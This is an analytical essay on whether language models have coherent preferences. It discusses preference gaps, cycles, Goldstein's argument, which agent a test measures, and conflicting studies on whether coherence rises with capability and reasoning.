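Suppose an assistant scores parks for play and for quiet, with equal weight on average, and s = 25, so that τ = 0.1. A skate park scores 8 for play and 1 for quiet, a lawn with a sandpit scores 3 and 5, and a plain lawn scores 2 and 5:

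| Comparison | Play | Quiet | Average gap | Noise | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skate park over lawn with sandpit | +5 | −4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 71% |
| Lawn with sandpit over plain lawn | +1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 100% |
| Skate park over plain lawn | +6 | −4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 84% |

The average gap is the same in the first two comparisons, but the assistant reverses itself in 29 per cent of trials in one and almost never in the other. A researcher could easily mistake these reversals for carelessness about skate parks. Benavoli and his co-authors call such an agent fully rational because it is consistent whenever its two utility functions agree.

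The assistant would fail one of the usual tests for noise, strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the skate park to beat the plain lawn every time. It would pass weak stochastic transitivity. Its win rates would also fit a mixture of rankings, since each weight produces one ranking. Some of the rankings that Chawla and colleagues found in language models could therefore be different ways of filling the same gaps.

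The result depends on the weight varying. An agent that always used the same weight would answer the same way every time, and a researcher who treated decisive choices as a sign of complete preferences would find no gaps in it. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticize ordinary utility models more generally for assuming completeness. Their suggested alternatives include models that give each option several values, or a range of values, instead of a single number.

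### How to look for gaps

Researchers would need to combine several kinds of question, because a gap can resemble something else in each of them:

| Method | What it can show | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the answers "equal" and "I cannot rank these" | Which pairs the model declines to rank | Developers may have trained the model to stay neutral |
| Repeat forced choices in both orders | How often the model reverses itself | Indifference and gaps can both give a win rate of 50 per cent, and a fixed way of breaking ties hides both |
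| Improve each option slightly | Whether the model is sensitive to small differences in value | The model may not notice the improvement, or may not value it |
| Offer a series of swaps in one conversation | Whether the model accepts a worse version of something it gave up | A model that remembers its earlier choices may avoid the loss and still have a gap |

The small improvement is the most informative of these, provided the researcher also compares the improved option with the original. Suppose a better layout adds 0.2 to the skate park's scores for both play and quiet. The assistant with two utility functions picks the improved skate park over the original every time, but the rate at which it picks the skate park over the lawn with the sandpit rises only from 71 to 78 per cent. An assistant with a single scale and a constant noise level of 0.9 would show the same rise, but would pick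 the improved skate park over the original only 59 per cent of the time.

That comparison doesn't rule out an assistant whose opinion of all skate parks changes from one trial to the next, since each change would affect both versions equally. To detect such an assistant, the researcher could add a park that is worse than the skate park for both play and quiet. An assistant with a gap in its preferences would never choose it, but one with an unstable opinion sometimes would.

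Buchanan and Foster's portfolios already provide part of this test. Position decided some of the choices that traded return against risk, but none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both. Gaps would produce this pattern, but so would a complete ranking in which many portfolios were nearly tied. Adding a little to the return of each portfolio in turn would help distinguish these explanations, because a small increase should settle a near-tie but not a gap.

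## Whose preferences does a test of a language model measure?

Suppose a town clerk prefers park A to park B, the treasurer prefers B to C, and the mayor prefers C to A. These preferences form a cycle, but none of the officials is incoherent, because no one person holds all three. Researchers usually ask a language model about each pair of options in a separate conversation, so different agents could be giving the answers. A cycle in the answers is incoherent only if one agent gave them all.

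### Model, persona or conversation

The preferences that a test measures could belong to the trained model, which produces the answers in every conversation. They could instead belong to a persona, which is a character the model can take on many times, such as a cautious financial adviser. A single conversation could also count as an agent, with preferences that last only until it ends.

| Candidate | Answers that have to fit together | A cycle across three separate conversations |
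|---|---|---|
| Trained model | All of them, whatever the prompt | Incoherent |
| Persona | Those given in the same character | Incoherent if one character gave all three |
| Conversation | Those in that conversation | Not incoherent |

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares these candidates as possible minds. It reports that David Chalmers and others dismissed the trained model as a candidate because models behave so incoherently across contexts. It also considers the view that personas persist in the model between conversations. A user attached to a character called Aura can start a new conversation and coax the model back into being Aura. If this is the same Aura, her answers in both conversations have to be consistent with each other. If training removed every persona but one, the persona and the model would become the same candidate.

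### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the trained model can't be a fully coherent agent because of how it produces answers. His argument has five steps:

1. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next.
2. It answers by taking the likeliest word or by drawing a word at random according to the probabilities.
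3. In an ideally rational model, these probabilities track meaning. For example, "yes" is as likely after "Is A true?" as "no" is after "Is A not true?"
4. The model is uncertain how a question about preferences will be answered, so it spreads its probability over several rankings.
5. Its choices therefore form cycles.

Goldstein supports the third step with the example of models that learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space but couldn't answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?" That looks like a failure of rationality, and a model whose probabilities depended on meaning would avoid it.

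His example of a cycle uses four rankings of three actions:

| Ranking | Probability | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |
| Likeliest answer | | A (0.6) | B (0.6) | C (0.6) |

A model that always gives the most likely answer will pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though its probabilities track meaning perfectly and each ranking behind them is coherent.

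Goldstein traces the problem to the difference between picking the most likely answer and picking the best option. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.4 to the answer "30 per cent", 0.3 to "10 per cent" and 0.3 to "20 per cent". The most likely answer is 30 per cent, but a person with the same doubts would average the three figures, weighted by their probabilities, and answer 21 per cent. Averages of coherent probabilities are also coherent. Averaging would also remove the cycle. If each ranking in the table gives its options 2, 1 and 0 points, then A, B and C each average 1 point, and an agent that went by the averages would be indifferent between them.

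### Do the choices have to form a cycle?

A model can spread its probability over every ranking without its most likely answers forming a cycle, although Goldstein says that a cycle is guaranteed once the probability is spread over enough rankings. Suppose a model gives the ranking A, B, C a probability of 0.3 and each of the other five rankings 0.14. Then A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with a probability of 0.58, so the most likely answers follow a single ranking. The same holds for any number of options if the uncertainty is just noise around one set of scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model, because the most likely answer is then always the option with the higher score.

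A model that draws one of two rankings at random for each question can produce a cycle if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A. If they are A, B, C and B, A, C, it can't, because C loses every comparison, though its answers about A and B would still conflict from one conversation to the next. Goldstein's claim that any two rankings are enough is therefore too strong. A model that drew from the four rankings in the table would produce a cycle 28 per cent of the time.

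Goldstein grants that the problem is smaller if the rankings a model is uncertain about largely agree with each other. The evidence suggests that they often do, since the most likely answers contained no cycle in most of Wasson and colleagues' sets of moral choices. So the argument shows how a model can have cyclic preferences without any fault in its probabilities, but not that every model must have them.

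### Models trained with rewards, and models that reason first

Goldstein supports the fourth step by appealing to how models learn to predict text. People answer the same question differently, so a good predictor spreads its probability over several answers. Training also penalises overconfident predictions. He mentions reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's ratings of its answers, but considers it irrelevant.

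It doesn't affect the first two steps, since a model trained this way still draws its words from probabilities, but it does affect the fourth. This training rewards answers that people rate highly, whether or not they are common in the training text. If people reliably rate one answer above the others, the model can get more reward by giving that answer nearly all the probability. A model that gave nearly all the probability to one ranking would satisfy the first three steps but rarely produce a cycle.

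Goldstein considers models with such extreme probabilities and models that stop tracking meaning. A model of the second kind might first choose between A and B and between B and C, then make its choice between A and C fit the other two. He replies that both kinds of model would predict text less accurately. This objection is weaker when developers have since rewarded the model for something other than accurate prediction.

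Some models seem nearly certain of their choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) had four models play several standard economic games 100 times each. When GPT-4o had $100 to divide with another player, it consistently gave away $50. When it received an offer instead, it would accept as little as $1 in all 100 runs. The answers of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, varied much more. The experiment shows that models need not be as uncertain as Goldstein assumes, though it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

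A model that reasons before answering could also avoid cycles by writing down a score for each park and picking the highest, which is the kind of calculation Goldstein says next-word prediction can't replace. But the model draws the words of its reasoning from probabilities too, so if it starts from children's play in one conversation and from quiet in another, its final answers may still follow different rankings. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found in 2026 that models which used more reasoning satisfied the axioms of expected utility much better. He also cites tests of forecasts in which substantial inconsistencies remained despite long reasoning.

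### The conversation as the agent

The most important reply Goldstein considers is that each conversation may be its own agent. All of his cycles come from questions asked in separate conversations. Within one conversation, the model receives all the earlier text each time it answers, including its own choices, so it can make later choices consistent with them.

Goldstein's table shows how this could work. Suppose the model treats each of its answers as ruling out the rankings that disagree with it:

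1. It picks A over B. Only A, B, C and C, A, B remain, with probabilities of two thirds and one third.
2. It picks B over C. Only A, B, C remains.
3. It picks A over C, and there is no cycle.

If the researcher asks about C and A first, the model picks C, so only the three rankings that put C above A remain. Two of those three also put B above A, so it picks B over A next. A comes last in this conversation, although it came first in the other one. The model's choices are coherent within each conversation, but the order of the questions decided which preferences they showed.

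Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, which means sticking to a plan. He leaves open whether such a conversation has coherent preferences that its first answers created, or incoherent preferences that its first answers constrain. The choices would look the same either way.

Seeing its earlier answers doesn't always make a model consistent. Wang and colleagues gave their four models 25 budgets to spend and calculated the cost-efficiency index, on which 1 is perfectly consistent. They either asked about one budget at a time, with the earlier choices in view, or put all 25 in one prompt:

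| Model | Risk, one at a time | Risk, all at once | Sharing, one at a time | Sharing, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.968 | 0.756 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.994 | 0.889 |

A model that answers all 25 questions in one reply can refer to its earlier answers. Yet the two small models became much less consistent when they answered this way, so for them even a single conversation isn't a very coherent agent.

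The model might also contain an agent with coherent preferences that the model's answers fail to express. Goldstein imagines a person trapped in a language model who can control only the probabilities of its next words. Her friends outside would see incoherent bets and couldn't work out what she wanted. But she could make her bets coherent by putting nearly all the probability on one answer each time, so the story also depends on the fourth step. Goldstein doubts that the internal states researchers have found so far are beliefs, because they don't combine with desires to produce choices. If there were such an agent, forced choices wouldn't measure its preferences.

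### Do coherence norms apply to a language model?

A model that fails a test of coherence isn't necessarily irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes irrational systems, which break the rules of rationality, from arational ones, such as toasters, to which the rules don't apply.

They argue that a model trained only to predict text is arational. Its task is to match its training text, which is full of contradictions, so demanding coherence would interfere with the task. But developers can then train the model to be truthful, for example by having people reward true answers. Its internal states may then count as beliefs, which are defective if they are false. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so the norm of coherence applies to this model as it does to people.

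Even then, it is hard to tell why a truthful model contradicts itself. It may be failing to be rational or reproducing contradictions in its original training text. Hofweber and his co-authors suggest training new models on text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction. They report that in related experiments, a model's probabilities seemed to track how incoherent its training text was.

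Their argument is about beliefs, and it doesn't extend easily to preferences. If rationality leaves values open, there may be no truth about which park is best, and so nothing for a model's ranking to match. Training a model to be truthful would then give us no reason to expect it to rank the parks consistently.

A better reason may come from what the model is for. If developers train an assistant to act for a town council, cyclic preferences could waste the council's money, so coherence is part of doing the job well. A model that writes dialogue for many fictional characters has no such job, and its characters ought to disagree. On this view, whether a cycle is a failure depends on both how the model was made and what people use it for.

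### Fixing a role

Andrews recommends giving a model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and checking consistency only within that batch. He reasons that the axioms apply to a single agent's choices, and that it isn't clear that answers given in different roles should agree.

If the office assistant had bought its first basket as a coffee lover and its second as a tea lover, neither character would have contradicted itself. But Andrews still counts a contradiction against a model if it changes its answer because the same question is worded differently.

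Fixing a role doesn't guarantee a single agent. Many characters with different values could be "an adviser to a town council", and the model might play a different one each time. A more detailed role would narrow the choice, but if every prompt had its own role, no two answers could conflict. The researcher has to decide how much a role should specify, and that will often depend on what users expect to stay the same.

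The role a model is given might also affect how coherent it is. In *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, Wen (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-mini different role descriptions and had it spend 100 points on two goods at varying prices. The average cost-efficiency index was 0.916 for a basic agent with no specialism, 0.298 for an economist and 0.127 for a biotechnology expert. Wen concludes that specialists focus so much on their own field's concerns that they neglect the overall trade-off.

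These scores are too low for that explanation to be convincing. To get a score of 0.127 from two purchases, an agent has to spend about 98 per cent of its budget on one good when that good costs nearly eight times as much as it does at the other purchase, and then do the same with the other good. Misreading the prices might explain this, but a biotechnologist's values wouldn't. Wen also gives a score of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 from the study by Chen and colleagues, who reported averages above 0.99 for their original questions. And the basic agent apparently violated GARP in 99 of 100 sets of choices, so the experts can hardly have violated it more often.

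Wang and colleagues found no such effect. They compared 14 personas, including several occupations, with no persona, across four models and two kinds of budget. None of the 112 comparisons showed a significant change in the cost-efficiency index. Chen and colleagues also found that telling GPT-3.5 to be a certain age or gender made little difference to its consistency.

In the economic games, by contrast, personas significantly changed the choices in 36 per cent of comparisons, and occupations in 48 per cent. Personas therefore seem to affect what a model values more than how coherent those values are, as we would expect if each persona were a separate and fairly coherent agent. But Wang and colleagues let the models see their earlier purchases, so a persona might be less consistent across separate conversations.

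### Values that change and values that conflict

A model's values change if it follows different rankings from one conversation to the next. They conflict if its preferences form a cycle within a single conversation.

The park assistant might rank the designs A, B, C after a discussion of children's play, B, C, A after one about quiet, and C, A, B after one about cost. As with Jim's adviser, its pooled answers would form a cycle even though its values never conflicted.

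Asking about all three pairs in one conversation could hide a conflict, because the assistant can make its later answers fit its earlier ones. A researcher can avoid this by making three copies of the conversation after the discussion of play and asking about a different pair in each. The copies share everything up to that point, but none contains the answers given in the others. This can't be done with a person, who would remember the earlier questions.

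| Comparison | If values change between conversations | If values conflict within one |
|---|---|---|
| One pair in each copy of the same conversation | The answers fit one ranking | The answers form a cycle |
| The same test after different discussions | Each discussion leads to its own ranking | Cycles appear after at least some discussions |
| All three pairs in one conversation, in different orders | The ranking stays the same whatever the order | The answers form a cycle, or the ranking depends on the order |

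The researcher would need many copies for each pair, since a single answer could be a mistake. Even then, an assistant that drew a new ranking for every answer could produce the same cycles as one whose values conflict. A language model carries nothing from one answer to the next except the text of the conversation, so any ranking it keeps has to come from that text. If neither the discussion of play nor the assistant's role settles how it ranks the parks, it has no single ranking in that conversation. For a council that has to rely on the answers, the lack of a single ranking is as much of a problem as conflicting values.

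## Are more capable language models more coherent?

In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported that language models become more coherent as they become more capable. If that is right, cycles like the park assistant's should become rare without anyone trying to remove them. In 2026, Ajayi and colleagues tested newer models on some of the same outcomes and found substantial incoherence, with no steady improvement as models got larger. The two studies conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things.

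### One scale for 500 outcomes

The outcomes in Mazeika's test include an asteroid devastating the Earth, a rise in American interest rates, a gift of ten dollars, and a job as a fry cook at McDonald's. The paper's main text reports 23 models, but its appendix lists 33. They range from Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers ordered them by score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, so a "larger" model in their results is usually one that scored higher on this exam.

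For each model, they looked for a single set of utilities that would explain its choices. They used the same kind of noisy scale as in the skate park example, with an average utility μ and a standard deviation σ for each outcome:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y))

Utilities with two adjustable numbers for every outcome will always fit a model's choices to some extent, so the researchers tested them on pairs they had left out of the fit. They counted how often the utilities predicted the option the model usually picked. These predictions were more accurate for models with higher MMLU scores. The researchers could also predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, with more success in larger models.

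The researchers studied completeness using a model's average confidence, which is high when its win rates are close to 0 or 1. More capable models were more decisive. But a model that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes also has complete preferences, and its confidence would be low because its win rates would all be one half. The researchers call confidence a proxy and add that decisive preferences could still be arranged at random.

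To test transitivity, the researchers drew sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability that a model's preferences among them formed a cycle. This probability fell sharply as capability rose, to below 1 per cent for the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for choosing at random.

A lower cycle rate doesn't always mean that a model has a better-ordered set of preferences. Suppose a model tends to follow the ranking A, B, C, with the same win rate p for all three pairs, and we draw one answer for each pair. The chance that the three answers form a cycle is p × (1 − p):

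| Win rate for each pair | Chance of a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

The ranking is the same in every row, and the cycles disappear only because the model becomes more decisive. If the researchers drew answers this way, their trends in confidence and cycles are partly the same trend.

They also checked whether the utilities fit together when outcomes are uncertain. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028", for example, should equal the average utility of the possible winners, weighted by how likely each is. More capable models came closer to this. In another test, the researchers described 20 situations in which a starting state leads to a good or a bad ending with known probabilities. If a state leads to the good ending 70 per cent of the time, its value should be:

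value of state = 0.7 × value of good ending + 0.3 × value of bad ending

Again, more capable models fitted better. The fit was much worse when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, such as ones where hard work made a promotion less likely, so a good fit wasn't guaranteed whatever probabilities were used.

### Improving an outcome step by step

Ajayi and colleagues think this evidence is weak, because it's easy to find a utility function for a fixed list of outcomes. Trust in a model should depend on whether its preferences carry over to new cases. If it prefers one outcome to another, it should normally still prefer the first when that outcome gets better.

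They took 146 of Mazeika's outcomes and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a seven-step ladder for each. The original outcome is step 4. Steps 1 to 3 have less of whatever makes the outcome good, and steps 5 to 7 have more. If the outcome is a new town park, step 1 might be a park with broken swings and no shade, and step 7 a beautiful park with everything in good repair. GPT-5.5 then checked the ladders, and the researchers kept 100.

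Each tested model compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, in 20 trials per pair. This produced 3,000 curves per model, each with seven win rates. A curve passes if it never falls from one step to the next. Suppose the park's win rates against a kayak, from step 1 to step 7, are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. This curve passes, but it would fail if the fifth number were 0.45.

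A model could fail because it disagreed with the researchers about which step was better. For example, someone who likes neglected parks would produce falling curves without contradicting herself. To rule this out, the researchers had the models compare the steps within each ladder. On average, the models picked the higher step about 97 per cent of the time.

Because of this agreement, the test measures whether a model contradicts itself. A model does so if, for example, it prefers step 5 to step 4 and step 4 to the kayak, but prefers the kayak to step 5. All three preferences are the model's own, so the researchers don't have to assume that a better-kept park is worth more, whereas tests with portfolios assume that a higher return is worth more.

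GPT-5.4 with reasoning chose the step the researchers ranked higher in every direct comparison on 85 of the 100 ladders, but Ministral 3B did so on only 12. If all the disagreements were about neighbouring steps, the models overall rejected the researchers' order in about one in eleven comparisons between neighbouring steps. Some of the falls in the curves may therefore be consistent with the model's own preferences.

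The table shows how often each model agreed with the ladders, how many of its curves never fell, and how many showed a statistically significant rise:

| Model | Reasoning | Agreed with ladder | Never fell | Significant rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | On | 98.2% | 80.1% | 58.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 98.8% | 76.0% | 63.5% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | On | 97.5% | 70.7% | 75.8% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | Off | 98.6% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
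| GLM-4.5 Base | Off | Not measured | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | On | 94.2% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Off | 97.7% | 71.9% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | On | 99.4% | 58.6% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Off | 99.0% | 41.3% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | On | 99.2% | 74.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Off | 98.4% | 54.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | On | 98.5% | 58.2% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Off | 95.8% | 25.3% | 86.1% |
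| Mistral Small | On | 98.9% | 59.8% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 95.9% | 60.0% | 81.5% |
| Ministral 3B | Off | 90.8% | 58.2% | 83.6% |

On average, 59.5 per cent of curves never fell. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to score close to 100 per cent and conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent these models are.

Coherence scores don't rise steadily with model size. Mini, the middle model of the GPT-5.4 family, did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The researchers suggest that distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, might make small models more coherent. They didn't test this, and three models from one family provide little evidence about the effect of size.

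### How much can a curve show?

A flat curve passes because it never falls. If the alternative to the park is saving a child's life, a model may choose the child at all seven steps. Those choices are coherent, but they provide little evidence about whether the model would respond consistently to a better park.

This matters most for Claude Opus 4.6, which has the highest score and notably flat average curves. With reasoning on, 80.1 per cent of its curves never fell but only 58.0 per cent rose significantly, so at least 22 per cent passed without a significant rise. That minimum is below 1 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid without reasoning, which had almost the same score. Across the table's 16 rows, the last two columns have a correlation of about −0.5, so a high score may partly reflect a lack of response to the ladder. Some flat curves near one half could also come from gaps in a model's preferences,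 which a small improvement wouldn't close.

The significance test is also flawed because it treats the trials as independent, when at a temperature of 0 the ten trials in each order mostly repeat one answer. Suppose a model always picks the kayak, except that at step 7 it picks the park when the park comes first. The park's win rate is 0 for six steps and 0.5 for the seventh. The model has changed only one answer, but the rise is highly significant because the test counts that answer ten times.

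At the same time, the passing standard is very strict. Suppose a model prefers the park to the kayak at every step, but slips at random in 1 per cent of trials. It would fail on about 69 per cent of such curves, because a win rate of 19 out of 20 counts as a fall if it comes after 20 out of 20. Slips should be rarer at a temperature of 0, but developers' servers don't always return the same answer to the same prompt. Most of the curves were close to a smooth trend. On average, the nearest curve to each one that only rose or only fell accounted for 93 per cent of the variation.

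The lowest score, from GLM-4.5 Base, may be partly an artefact of this strictness. The model was trained only to predict text, and the researchers scored it from its probabilities instead of counting its answers. Exact probabilities are almost never equal, so even a model whose answers didn't depend on the step would produce tiny falls. In the appendix, the researchers instead attribute the score to a strong trend in the wrong direction in the base model's curves, which is hard to reconcile with the table, where 87.4 per cent of them rise significantly.

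The quality of the ladders is a smaller worry. GPT-5.5 judged whether neighbouring steps differed only in the property they were meant to vary, and its verdict was inconclusive for 115 of the 146 original ladders. The researchers kept those ladders unless they failed another check, so a step might be better than its neighbour in one way and worse in another. But a model that prefers one of the two steps when it compares them directly still contradicts itself if it ranks them the other way when comparing each with a kayak.

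### Choosing between questions to answer

A larger study of recent models supports the claim that more capable models tend to be more coherent. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from ten developers, including Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek R1, o3, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. They measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index because many of these models score close to full marks on MMLU. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 and GPT-5.4 scored 57.

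In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions from an online forum to answer, and then had to answer it. The questions came in 20 separate groups of ten, which makes 900 pairs and 2,400 triples. In another experiment, the models chose between work tasks from GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, and began the one they chose. These tasks came in 20 groups of nine.

More capable models had fewer cycles among the forum questions. The correlation between the index and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67, so the index accounts for a little under half of the variation between models. The researchers repeated the calculation with six other measures, and the correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.82. One of those measures was the model's release date, which had a correlation of −0.69, so the trend could reflect something other than capability that developers have changed over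 time.

Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models had stronger preferences. As in Mazeika's study, this makes the cycle rate harder to interpret, because stronger preferences produce fewer cycles even if the model's ranking stays the same.

### Is a position-biased model incoherent?

Position bias can also produce cycles. Wang's team put the two options in a random order each time, so if a model always picks whichever comes first, its choices between options are as random as coin flips, and a quarter of its triples will be cyclic. Llama 3.3 70B came close to always picking the first option on the work tasks. When two tasks were equally attractive, the odds that it would pick the first were about 257 to 1.

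Excluding the models with a strong position bias weakened the results:

| | All 20 models | Without strongly biased models |
|---|---|---|
| Forum questions | −0.67 | −0.60 (14 models) |
| Work tasks | −0.41 to −0.63, on six other measures of capability | −0.25 (13 models) |

A correlation of −0.25 among 13 models could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues nevertheless consider the results for all 20 models more representative, because intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or conflicting values.

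Mazeika and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model which always answers "A" may be expressing indifference. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between a car and $3,000, it picked A in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it took the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it took the car. Across many models, utilities also predicted other choices better when they counted answers that depended on position as ties.

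This is good evidence that position bias often appears when a model has no strong preference, but it doesn't show that the model is exactly indifferent. If GPT-4o preferred $3,100 to $3,000 but still answered "A" in both orders at $3,100, the small-improvement test would count against indifference. Mazeika's three sums are too far apart to show whether this happens.

It makes sense for a researcher to average over both orders when measuring what a model prefers, since the order is irrelevant to the options. If the aim is to learn how well the model would serve a council, it makes more sense to keep the cycles, because the council will see each pair in only one order.

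### Does reasoning make models more coherent?

In the ladder study, the share of curves that never fell rose with reasoning by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.4 Nano, 20 for Mini and 17 for the full model. But it rose by only 4 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2 for Nemotron, and it dropped from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent for GLM-4.5 Hybrid. The models also had different amounts of space to reason, because the researchers capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for GPT-5.4 and 3,000 for the others.

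With reasoning, the share of significantly rising curves also fell by 9 to 12 points in all three GPT-5.4 models. Some of their improvement may therefore come from choosing more firmly, which flattens the curves, rather than from responding more consistently to better outcomes.

Wang and colleagues found less position bias in models that could reason. On the work tasks, the reasoning models' average bias was equivalent to picking the favoured position 64 per cent of the time when the tasks were equally attractive, compared with 92 per cent for the other models. Most of the highest-scoring models in their study could reason, so reasoning may explain part of the apparent effect of capability.

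*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) scores language models by the proportion of their decisions that satisfy the axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering scored higher than those that didn't, across several families and sizes.

Some of these tests leave the model to interpret the question, while others give it an explicit goal, which changes what they measure. If a researcher tells a model to make as much money as possible, rationality no longer leaves its values open, and each choice has a correct answer. A model that gets one wrong may be bad at arithmetic or at following instructions, even if its own preferences are coherent.

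Reasoning models tended to adopt such a goal even when nobody gave them one. In the paper's example, a model can choose between $5 for certain and a 10 per cent chance of $100. It calculates that the gamble is worth $10 on average, adopts the goal of maximising its profit, and gambles. Qwen3-4B, a small model that Tak and colleagues studied in detail, switched to the gamble almost exactly where the gamble's average payoff exceeded the certain sum.

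An agent that always maximises its average payoff satisfies all four axioms. Reasoning may therefore make a model coherent about money by leading it to apply this formula. But the axioms give no reason to prefer this formula. A cautious person who would rather have the $5 can also satisfy them, and an assistant acting for her should not gamble.

No such formula exists for ranking parks or religions, so reasoning might help less there. The ladder study offers some support for this. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 56 to 90 per cent on ladders about life and species, but only from 7 to 10 per cent on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements about religion in their training text. But the religion category contains only one ladder, and life and species only four, so the difference may be due more to those particular ladders than to their subjects.

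Coherence also varies with a model's state. Tak and colleagues induced emotions in Qwen3-4B by describing the emotion in the prompt or by changing the model's internal activity directly. Both methods made the model comply slightly less with the axioms, and stronger versions had a larger effect. When the prompt told the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. A coherence score from neutral prompts may therefore not hold when a user is frightened or angry and the model takes on the same mood.

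### When "incoherence" means variance

Some researchers use "incoherence" for a different quantity, the share of a model's error that comes from random variation. The measure starts from a standard result in statistics:

average squared error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose three models each estimate the population of Chicago three times, and the correct answer is 2.7 million:

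| Answers, in millions | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7, 3.7, 3.7 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2.7, 3.7, 4.7 | 1 | 0.67 | 40% |
| 1.7, 2.7, 3.7 | 0 | 0.67 | 100% |

The model in the last row is the most accurate on average but has the worst score, because all of its remaining error is random. A more capable model can therefore look less coherent on this measure just because it makes fewer systematic errors.

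Nobody could calculate this score for the park assistant, because without a correct ranking of the parks, its answers have no bias to measure. A researcher could report the variance alone, but variance and cycles can each occur without the other. An assistant that picks A over B, B over C and C over A every time has a cycle but no variance. If it instead followed a new ranking in each conversation, its answers would vary a great deal, even though it would never contradict itself within a conversation. Evidence about how variance changes with capability therefore can't confirm or refute Mazeika's finding about cycles.

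### Why the studies disagree

The four studies differ in the models they tested, in what they mean by capability, and in what they count as incoherent:

| Study | Models | Capability or comparison | What counts as incoherent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 33, up to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | MMLU score | Cycles among three outcomes | Less with capability |
| Ajayi and colleagues | 16 configurations, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Model size | Any fall in a seven-step curve | No steady trend with size |
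| Wang and colleagues | 20, up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Artificial Analysis index | Cycles among three questions or tasks | Less with capability, but uncertain for tasks |
| Tak and colleagues | Several families, with Qwen3-4B in most detail | Reasoning on or off | Violations of four axioms | Less with reasoning |

The same model could have a cycle rate below 1 per cent and a failure rate of 40 per cent, because one bad triple is enough to fail a curve. Each curve in the ladder study contains 21 triples, each made up of two steps of the ladder and the comparison statement. If every failed curve had exactly one bad triple, the average failure rate of 40.5 per cent would mean that 1.9 per cent of triples were bad. For Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, the figure would be 0.9 per cent. These are minimums, since a failed curve can contain several bad triples.

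Many of the bad triples wouldn't be cycles, either. A cycle appears only if the win rate falls from above one half to below it. If the park beats the kayak in 90 per cent of trials at step 4 and in 80 per cent at step 5, the curve fails and the drop violates strong stochastic transitivity, as the skate park's win rates did. But the model still usually prefers the park at both steps.

Some options are also harder to rank consistently than others. An asteroid strike, ten dollars and a fall in global poverty differ so much in value that a model needs only a rough idea of what people value to rank them consistently. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are much closer in value, so a small change in how a model weighs one comparison can put them in the wrong order. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable, and they suspect that the models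 learn similar values from overlapping training text. If so, some of the improvement in coherence may come from learning which outcomes most people consider good.

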